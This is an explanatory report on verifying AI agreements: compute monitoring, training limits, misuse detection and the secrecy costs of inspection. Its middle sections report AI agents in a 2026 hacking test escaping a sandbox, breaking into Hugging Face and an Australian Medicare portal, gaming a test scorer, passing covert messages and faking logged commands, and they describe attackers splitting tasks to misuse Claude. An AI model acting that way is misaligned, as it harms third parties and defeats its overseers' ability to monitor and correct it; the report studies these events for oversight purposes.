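Cankaya's design combines recomputation with network taps. Inspectors would split the optical fibre that connects a group of chips to the outside world, giving a tap a copy of all the traffic. The tap would hash the traffic without interpreting it and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator would receive a copy of everything the tap sent and could confirm that it contained no secrets.

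The operator would keep the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and write a list matching the codes to its jobs. Later, the inspector would choose codes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure room on its premises. The room would hold two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. Each set would reassemble the data, rerun the job and check for a violation. A result would leave the room only if both sets produced it.

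Ordinary AI chips would do the heavy calculation in that room, but neither side would need to trust them completely. A much simpler trusted device would give them the inputs and withhold the recorded result, so a compromised chip could not copy the expected answer and would have to do the calculation to produce a match.

The taps make it harder to leave a job out of the records. If the chips send out traffic that doesn't match any declared job, the operator has to explain it. A secret job could run without sending anything out, but its results would be of little use until they left the chips. Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for parts of it at short notice. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model.

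Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants engineers to be able to install it in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. Nobody has built the complete system, but the engineering company Amodo is working on several of its parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that such equipment should be able to prove, for example, that certain chips perform only inference and no training.

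| Part of the system | What engineers have demonstrated | What they still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps record traffic in stock exchanges and telephone networks; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt. | Taps that rival states can both trust, and that work at the speeds of the links between AI chips |
| Removal of hidden signals from network traffic | University researchers did this with a reprogrammed commercial switch. | A device with fixed circuits that is harder to tamper with |
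| Memory wipes | An early test on one rack took about a day and apparently left over 100 terabytes unwiped. | Wipes fast enough to repeat without stopping normal work for long |
| Timed memory checks | Researchers have tested these with a timer in or close to the device. | Checks that can tell one server's memory from another's over a network |
| Proof of which model replied | FlashProve works on a 400-billion-parameter model. | Lower costs, and proofs for the arithmetic that ordinary services use |

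The slow memory wipe illustrates why a prototype matters. The volatile memory in a group of chips takes tens of minutes to fill, but storage drives take hours. Moving the drives out of the monitored racks might solve much of the problem, though engineers would have to redesign how the racks load models.

In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that these tools are not ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

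AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states would not have to wait for such tools. It proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff communications, code and records of computer use. Inspectors with this much access might recognise a forbidden project without rerunning any computing jobs, but it is unclear whether either government would allow it.

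### Approved models only, or limited training?

Few engineers work on verification (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*), and they disagree about what to build first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which would confirm that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models, from training verification, which would confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

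AI 2040, a plan from the research group AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. This order makes technical sense because a machine can reproduce an answer from the approved model and the prompt, and a million-token prompt takes up only about two megabytes. Reproducing one training step of a very large model may require 10 to 20 terabytes of weights and other training data. Inspectors could therefore require the operator to reproduce every output from an approved model and a few megabytes of input. A large training run could not meet that requirement, so inspectors could detect it without understanding its code.

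Inference is also easier to isolate than training. Cankaya expects taps around groups of a few hundred chips to be enough, because the parts of one model can exchange data inside the group. For training, the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the cluster's much faster internal links.

The AI 2040 plan would also make training physically difficult. During training, racks of chips exchange large updates over a fast internal network. The plan would remove this network and limit the speed of the remaining connection, which carries prompts and answers. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update for a trillion-parameter model, assuming one byte per parameter.

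Developers can compress the updates and send them less often. The team behind Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed its updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. With the same compression and ten-second steps, the trillion-parameter run would be roughly ten times slower than normal. But the team combined updates from only about 20 copies of the model, and nobody knows how well the method works with thousands. The limit might therefore stop large training runs until developers find better ways round it.

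A ban on training is also a simple rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four ways to slow American AI development. The one that needs the least effort is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference.

Lui warns against staking all or most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she doesn't consider it useless or ask engineers to go straight to training verification. Inference-only verification mainly supports a global pause on training, while training verification, though arguably harder, would let some training continue. If governments turn out to want a limit instead of a pause, equipment that can only detect whether training took place could not show whether a permitted run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A complete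 pause would also stop developers from retraining a model to repair a dangerous fault, unless the agreement made an exception that inspectors could check.

Another difficulty is that inference can be part of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that developers may use additional inference to serve customers or in a more complex training programme. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts that a model learns from can take most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. A developer might have an approved model generate the attempts on monitored chips, then train on those attempts using a much smaller number of hidden chips.

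The list of approved models limits this trick. After each round of learning, the developer would want to use the improved model to generate the next attempts, but loading its new weights onto the monitored chips would break the rule. Frequent memory wipes would make it harder to smuggle the weights in gradually. The developer could still collect an approved model's answers and use them to train a smaller model elsewhere. Inference-only verification therefore makes secret training harder, but chip tracking is still necessary.

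Supporters of the AI 2040 order can also reply that verified training is the next step in their proposed sequence. Until then, governments could test a newly trained model before adding it to the approved list. This would let some development continue, but it relies on capability tests, with all their limits, and would not reveal how much compute went into the model.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to prove claims about a training run while keeping its contents secret. They argue that enforcement of compute thresholds now relies on self-reporting because no technical method exists to verify training. They want the extra cost to stay below 10%, since developers would refuse to double the price of their largest runs. Earlier proof systems handled only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about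 13 billion parameters. The title is therefore a claim about feasibility, and a demonstration on a leading model would be much stronger evidence.

Inference-only verification is the better first investment for an emergency pause between states because it needs less data and a simpler rule. It is a poor substitute for training verification for enforcing existing laws, which let companies train large models but impose duties when they do.

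### Dividing a company's compute

Governments could also slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that each company spends on making its models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep accounts for this purpose. In their illustration, the limit reduces capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers.

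For every job, each company would log the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, it would also record the code and datasets. For inference, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later went into training. The log would omit the text of conversations with customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. It would also link each research job to any AI agent that started it, so that an auditor could trace experiments that no person launched directly.

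AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

By the same formula, if the company has mislabelled 10% of that compute, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it has mislabelled 1%, the chance is 26%. Over a year of fortnightly reports, at least one sample would almost certainly include a mislabelled project even at the 1% rate, but the auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

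Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown. Companies could, for example, move work to computers outside the accounts or classify capability research as something else. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The design is still a proposal, and no audit has tested that figure.

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company with a million H100s could misuse 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A regulator who wants to bring capability research down from 66% to 20% might accept such an error, because most of the reduction would still happen. But the same error would be far too large for a treaty that bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

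Even with a perfect log, the auditor would have to decide what counts as capability research. The think tank IFP proposes moving resources from dangerous kinds of automated AI research to safer uses, which would also require someone to make a similar distinction. This is difficult because some of the research inside a company is dual-use. Hacking tasks written to test whether a model is dangerous could also be used to teach a model to hack. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful for building its successor.

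Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities toward the limit, even if it also improves safety. The auditor then doesn't have to judge the researchers' motives, but much safety research must compete with ordinary product development for the same limited compute. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and that there are many borderline cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use work outside the limit to make their models much more capable.

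An auditor may be unable to tell in advance whether that condition holds. For example, software that traces a model's skills back to its training data can help a developer find and remove the documents that taught it dangerous biology. The developer can use the same software to find the documents that made the model better at programming, and then collect more like them. The log would show the same code running on the same chips in either case, and the model's improvement at programming might not appear until the next version.

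## What can outputs in use show?

An inspector has to look at outputs to find out whether the results of a company's computing jobs harmed anybody, because a log of those jobs shows only how the chips spent their time. Outputs include answers, code, agents' actions and the traces those actions leave, such as a changed file on someone else's server. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

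The provider, meaning the company that runs the system, holds most of the evidence about outputs, but not all of it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests, answers and agents' actions | The provider | The provider controls them and may delete them. |
| Sampled conversations | The provider, or an inspector with access | A sample will probably miss rare misuse. |
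| Misuse reports | The provider, which publishes them | They cover only the cases the provider found and chose to describe. |
| Incident reports | The developer, the victim or a regulator | Somebody has to notice the incident first. |
| Records of the systems an agent reached | Victims, website owners and network companies | They may not reveal that an AI system was responsible, or whose it was. |
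| Provenance marks | The content carries them; the provider often has the tool that reads them. | Users can remove them. |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. This definition includes near misses, which can alert a regulator to a danger before it harms anyone.

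A provenance mark is a signal the provider builds into an output, such as a signed label on an image or a slight statistical preference for certain words in text. It can connect a forged photograph to a particular service, but it doesn't show who asked for the photograph or why. A missing mark proves little, because a user can strip the label or reword the text.

### The case for regulating uses

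Some writers would regulate mainly how people use a model, rather than the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. In one of their examples, a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may look like an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model. Vaynman and Volpe's agreements on behaviour and Hickey's limits on weapons platforms apply similar reasoning to states.

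Harm happens when a model is used, so an inspector who examines outputs in use doesn't have to predict harm from chips or test scores. A rule against breaking into hospital networks also leaves people free to use the same model to defend those networks. Such a rule stays relevant when training becomes cheaper, and many countries already have laws against hacking and fraud.

A record of use may also show purpose, which is hard to establish from chips or capability tests. If the logs show a model copying files from a foreign power company, the model's owner will find it hard to claim that the purpose was defensive. The inspector can also ask the power company whether it allowed the copying.

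But this evidence usually becomes available only after the damage is done, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge about their own proposal. Someone also has to observe the use, which is rarely possible when a model runs on a private computer.

Another problem is that rules about misuse normally assume a user who intends harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, no customer had asked them to, and OpenAI had not intended it. A regulator could still hold the company responsible for failing to contain its agents, but that would mean regulating how developers build and test models. Regulating uses therefore works better for fraud and other harms that a court can punish or repair than for catastrophic harms or accidents during development.

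### The same answer for two users

Text is usually harder to judge than actions, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. An account with a university address and months of questions about vaccine trials suggests research, but an attacker may work at a university or have stolen a researcher's password.

Attackers can also divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. The attackers gave Claude small technical tasks without explaining the larger purpose, and pretended to work for a legitimate security company.

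To recognise a divided project, a provider has to examine whole accounts and link those that seem to belong to the same person. But if an attacker spreads forty requests evenly over four companies, each company sees only ten, which may be too few to reveal the plan. An inspector with access to all four companies' records could put the requests together, but would also have to search through many innocent people's conversations.

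### One harmful message in a million

Providers can't have people read every conversation. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where companies describe their own practices, OpenAI lists classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis among its ways of detecting misuse. A classifier is a program that sorts messages, for example into acceptable and suspicious ones.

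Suppose that one message in a million is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A billion messages would include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier would catch 990. It would also flag about a million harmless messages, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. In general, the share of correct flags is:

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

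Here *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful messages the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless messages it flags.

| Harmful messages | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags in a billion messages | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
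| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% |

At one minute per flag, people would need nearly 17,000 hours to review the flags in the first row. A service with a billion messages a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight hours every day, and nearly everything they read would be innocent.

A provider can reduce this work by running a second check on the flagged messages. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 980 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages would remain. But the mistakes are probably related, since both checks may flag a virologist's question for the same reason. The remaining false alarms will therefore tend to affect people with a legitimate need for sensitive answers.

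Another approach is to look for conversations with warning signs, such as a worsening in the user's mood. OpenAI used AI judges to examine such conversations and found that they were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. This helps a company find faults in its models, but if one message in a million were harmful, doubling the rate would only raise it to one in 500,000. This sign could also miss attackers who are getting useful answers, since they have little reason to become annoyed.

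Random samples are even less useful here, because an inspector would need to sample about three million messages for a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

An inspector can more easily check whether the provider's classifier works as claimed. The inspector could mix 300 harmful test messages into ordinary traffic. If the classifier caught them all, the inspector could be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of messages of that kind. The result wouldn't cover kinds of misuse the inspector hadn't thought to test, or show how often users send harmful messages.

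### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

Agents' actions can leave more revealing evidence than single messages do, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out, found Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys on the internet, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs.

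OpenAI says it did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July. After an alert on its network, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies had kept their records separately, so the match was much stronger evidence than either company's account alone.

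OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed before the attack, but its incident responders did not understand its significance. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's research network, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, after an alert, responders linked agents' scans of the network to a hacking test and found that the agents were exchanging messages. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, others discovered that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, but resumed hacking tests two days later.

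Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

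Many of the entries were fragments of files that the agents had broken into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

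The records were less conclusive about why the agents attacked. People could interpret the agents' purpose differently even with their messages and written reasoning. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, described the agents as looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat without failing the test. OpenAI's report in August still described them as trying to steal solutions.

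Some of the agents had also tampered with the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked commands that differed from the ones the machine had run. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. The two reports may refer to different logs. Either way, an inspector needs records that the agents under inspection can't alter, preferably kept by someone other than the developer.

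The investigation also depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, supplied the data and had the right to remove confidential information, although the investigators say their report mentions any important removals they know of. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making several errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

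### Eighty-four days before Australia knew

Hugging Face detected its attackers itself, but in another incident that summer the victim apparently noticed nothing. An OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file.

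| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal. | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old records. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare. | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email. | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal. | 89 |
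| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach. | 98 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact relatively minor. The delay in detecting the breach was more worrying. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it. An inspector who relied on victims' reports would not have known about the breach.

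OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, then waited another 30 days to tell Australia. Better monitoring might have found the breach sooner, and a reporting deadline could have prevented the wait. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that OpenAI wrote to an inbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

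By OpenAI's account, monitoring has since become faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet, and a person began examining it three minutes later.

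OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system. A fast alert also helps only if the people who receive it respond, and in June they had let the test continue.

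### Where there may be no log to inspect

If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own chips, and no provider will have a record of what they do with it. Monitoring may encourage careful attackers to switch to these models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A fall in misuse on a company's service could therefore mean attackers have given up or have moved to systems nobody monitors. To find misuse of those systems, the inspector would have to rely on victims' records, seized computers and ordinary detective work.

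Use inside the developer's own company is also easy to miss. The Medicare and Hugging Face agents were both part of OpenAI's internal work and lacked the safeguards that its customers' systems have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could reduce models' tendency to break into its infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about the public product, but an inspector who examined only that product would have seen neither incident. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing of its leading models, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Outsiders still need a way to check that this monitoring covers everything.

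Some business customers don't allow the provider to keep their conversations. The provider can still check each message as it arrives and keep only a count or a warning, but it can't later search deleted text for a danger it didn't know about at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records that were nearly two months old. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, its August review could not have used them to find the breach.

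Military users may run a model on secret networks that the provider can't observe. Even if logs exist, a government is unlikely to show them to a rival, because its officers' questions to the model could reveal its plans and weaknesses. Watching the effects from outside may not help either, because an air strike planned with an AI system can look exactly like one planned by human staff. An agreement that forbids only the use of AI in planning would therefore be very hard to verify from the strike alone.

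### What outsiders can check in published reports

Providers' misuse reports describe methods that real attackers have used and that laboratory tests may not cover. But Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign didn't name the victims, and it included little technical information to help other security teams look for the same group. Readers had to trust Anthropic for most of the account, including its conclusion about who was responsible.

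Reports that lead to contact with victims are easier to check. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* called the attack on Hugging Face the most severe activity of its kind the company had identified. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity by 26 September. Each organisation can compare the warning with its own logs.

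But outsiders can't tell how many incidents the company missed. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. This is reassuring only if its search would probably have found one, and Anthropic's statement did not include enough information for outsiders to judge that.

Outsiders can sometimes use public traces to discover what a company has not disclosed. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

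Anyone can choose such a name, so the researchers also looked at when the activity stopped. It ended abruptly after people or organisations connected with OpenAI visited the wiki. After the researchers published their findings, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. A few days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases.

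These discoveries were possible because the wiki kept its history in public, which government servers and private company networks usually don't do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening.

More reported incidents may not mean that AI systems are behaving worse. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025, and a search over a longer period will probably find more incidents even if the agents' behaviour has not changed.

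## Can inspection avoid giving away secrets?

A state that has kept to an agreement may still refuse the inspection that would prove its compliance, because inspectors can see more than they came to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

Britain faced the trade-off in the early 1930s, when the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspectors would have revealed the shortage to everyone, including France, which relied on Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

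Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but also for guarding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A refusal to cooperate can support a presumption of violation, but here the presumption was wrong.

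Coe and Vaynman express the argument as a model of two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects one that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the state would gain from success, compared with being punished, and *k* is the programme's cost. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 80 and *k* is 1, *τ* must be at least 67%, or at least 33% if *G* is only 50.

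More access raises the chance of detecting cheating, but the monitor may also learn where to strike or how to win an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The two states can reach an agreement only if the access needed to deter cheating stays below that level. If governments believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, *G* is large, and deterring cheating will require the most access when their secrets are most valuable.

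In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals nothing useful in a conflict, because enough access can make detection as likely as the agreement requires. This assumption about access suits missile factories better than data centres, where an inspector learns almost nothing about what the chips are calculating by being in the room. A state could therefore expose many of its secrets and still fail to prove that it had complied.

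Historical evidence shows that governments worried about the trade-off in several important negotiations, but it is less clear how often the trade-off decided the outcome. For example, Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of the 1970s to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to the growing differences between missiles and space launchers.

### Three inspections or seven?

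In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 6% chance of reaching the test site, and seven would give them 14%. Real inspectors would choose more cleverly, but no calculation can show that 14% is enough and 6% is not.

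The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

Opponents of a complete ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects similar disputes over a compute threshold. Governments would have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. An opponent could present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

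### What each inspection exposes

The secrets at risk depend on the object of inspection.

| Object | What inspectors may learn besides compliance | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The pace of a laboratory's experiments; how much computing a state could mobilise, how quickly, and where its bottlenecks are | Competitors and rival armed forces |
| Data and code | Training methods, valuable datasets, and private or copyrighted material | Competitors, rival states and people with legal claims |
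| Capabilities | Where the model fails and which attacks get past its safeguards | Anyone who wants to defeat or misuse the model |
| Outputs | Users' health, business plans and political views; military users' questions | Governments, blackmailers and rival armed forces |

Compute records can give away secrets even if they contain only totals, rather than conversations or source code. Daley notes that a series of totals can reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and that records of faults can show how reliable a country's computing is. Inspectors might also work out which data centres support military or intelligence projects.

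Capability tests can also expose the inspector's secrets. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the questions, and the developer could use them to train the next version. The questions could also reveal sensitive information, such as what a government's experts know and fear about biological weapons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that efforts to widen access have concentrated on developers' security and neglected evaluators' privacy. Without that privacy, outsiders have less reason to trust the results.

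Evaluators would not have to send developers their test questions if developers gave them the model's weights, but the weights are the developer's most valuable secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the researchers behind a recent trial knew of no case in which a developer had handed over a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret.

### Separating the answer from everything else

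Daley's main requirement for an agreement is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to establish whether a state has complied without receiving the other information in its records, because a promise to ignore irrelevant secrets is not enough. The state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

Better analysis makes it harder for inspection to avoid giving away secrets. AI systems that help inspectors find a forbidden training run could also combine compute records with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and research papers to infer a laboratory's plans. A rival could also store the records and analyse them again with a more capable system years later. The inspected state therefore has to consider what its records might later reveal, and may supply less. Its rival then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more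 access. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

He calls it conjecture that compute monitoring could achieve this separation against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think this shows that a complete inspection system would work. Even a perfect filter would cover only the information that passes through it, and intelligence agencies would keep collecting the rest in other ways.

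One older method is managed access, used under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors enter a sensitive site, but the host may cover or lock away things unrelated to the inspection. This works best when the secret and the evidence are in different places. Inspectors can count chips with every screen covered. But to find out what the chips are computing, inspectors need information from the chips themselves, which may also hold a company's most valuable model.

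The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how much negotiators can gain by narrowing the question inspectors must answer. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles that were too small and mobile for satellites to monitor reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth aircraft and radar.

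The later proposal gave inspectors intrusive access to only one missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the remaining uncertainty acceptable. Soviet leaders had concluded that inspections might embarrass their armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power.

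AI inspectors could also receive only a yes or no answer to a question such as whether a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single answer reveals very little, but inspectors who can choose the threshold each time can learn much more. If a run used between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, they could determine the amount to within 1% by asking ten such questions. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

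Repeating the same question can also reveal too much. Weekly answers about whether a large training run was in progress would show a rival roughly when a laboratory's biggest projects began and ended. Quarterly answers would reveal less, but a 90-day run could start and finish between two of them.

The sensor measured a physical difference between missiles. But a yes-or-no answer about a training run has to come from a calculation on secret records, and both sides need to trust the machine that performs it.

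### Testing a model without seeing it

A trusted execution environment can run a calculation on secrets that belong to two parties. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models. AISI supplied test questions from five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of its confidential tests. Each organisation also prepared a mock version of what it supplied, in the same format but with invented contents, so that a researcher could write and try out the test program without seeing the originals.

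Both organisations reviewed the program and had to approve it before it could run. They then encrypted the model and the questions and sent them to the sealed part of an H100 and its host computer in Microsoft's cloud. The program ran GPT-2 on the questions, returned the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down. Neither organisation had to give the other its original files, but the outside researcher could see the full design of the model.

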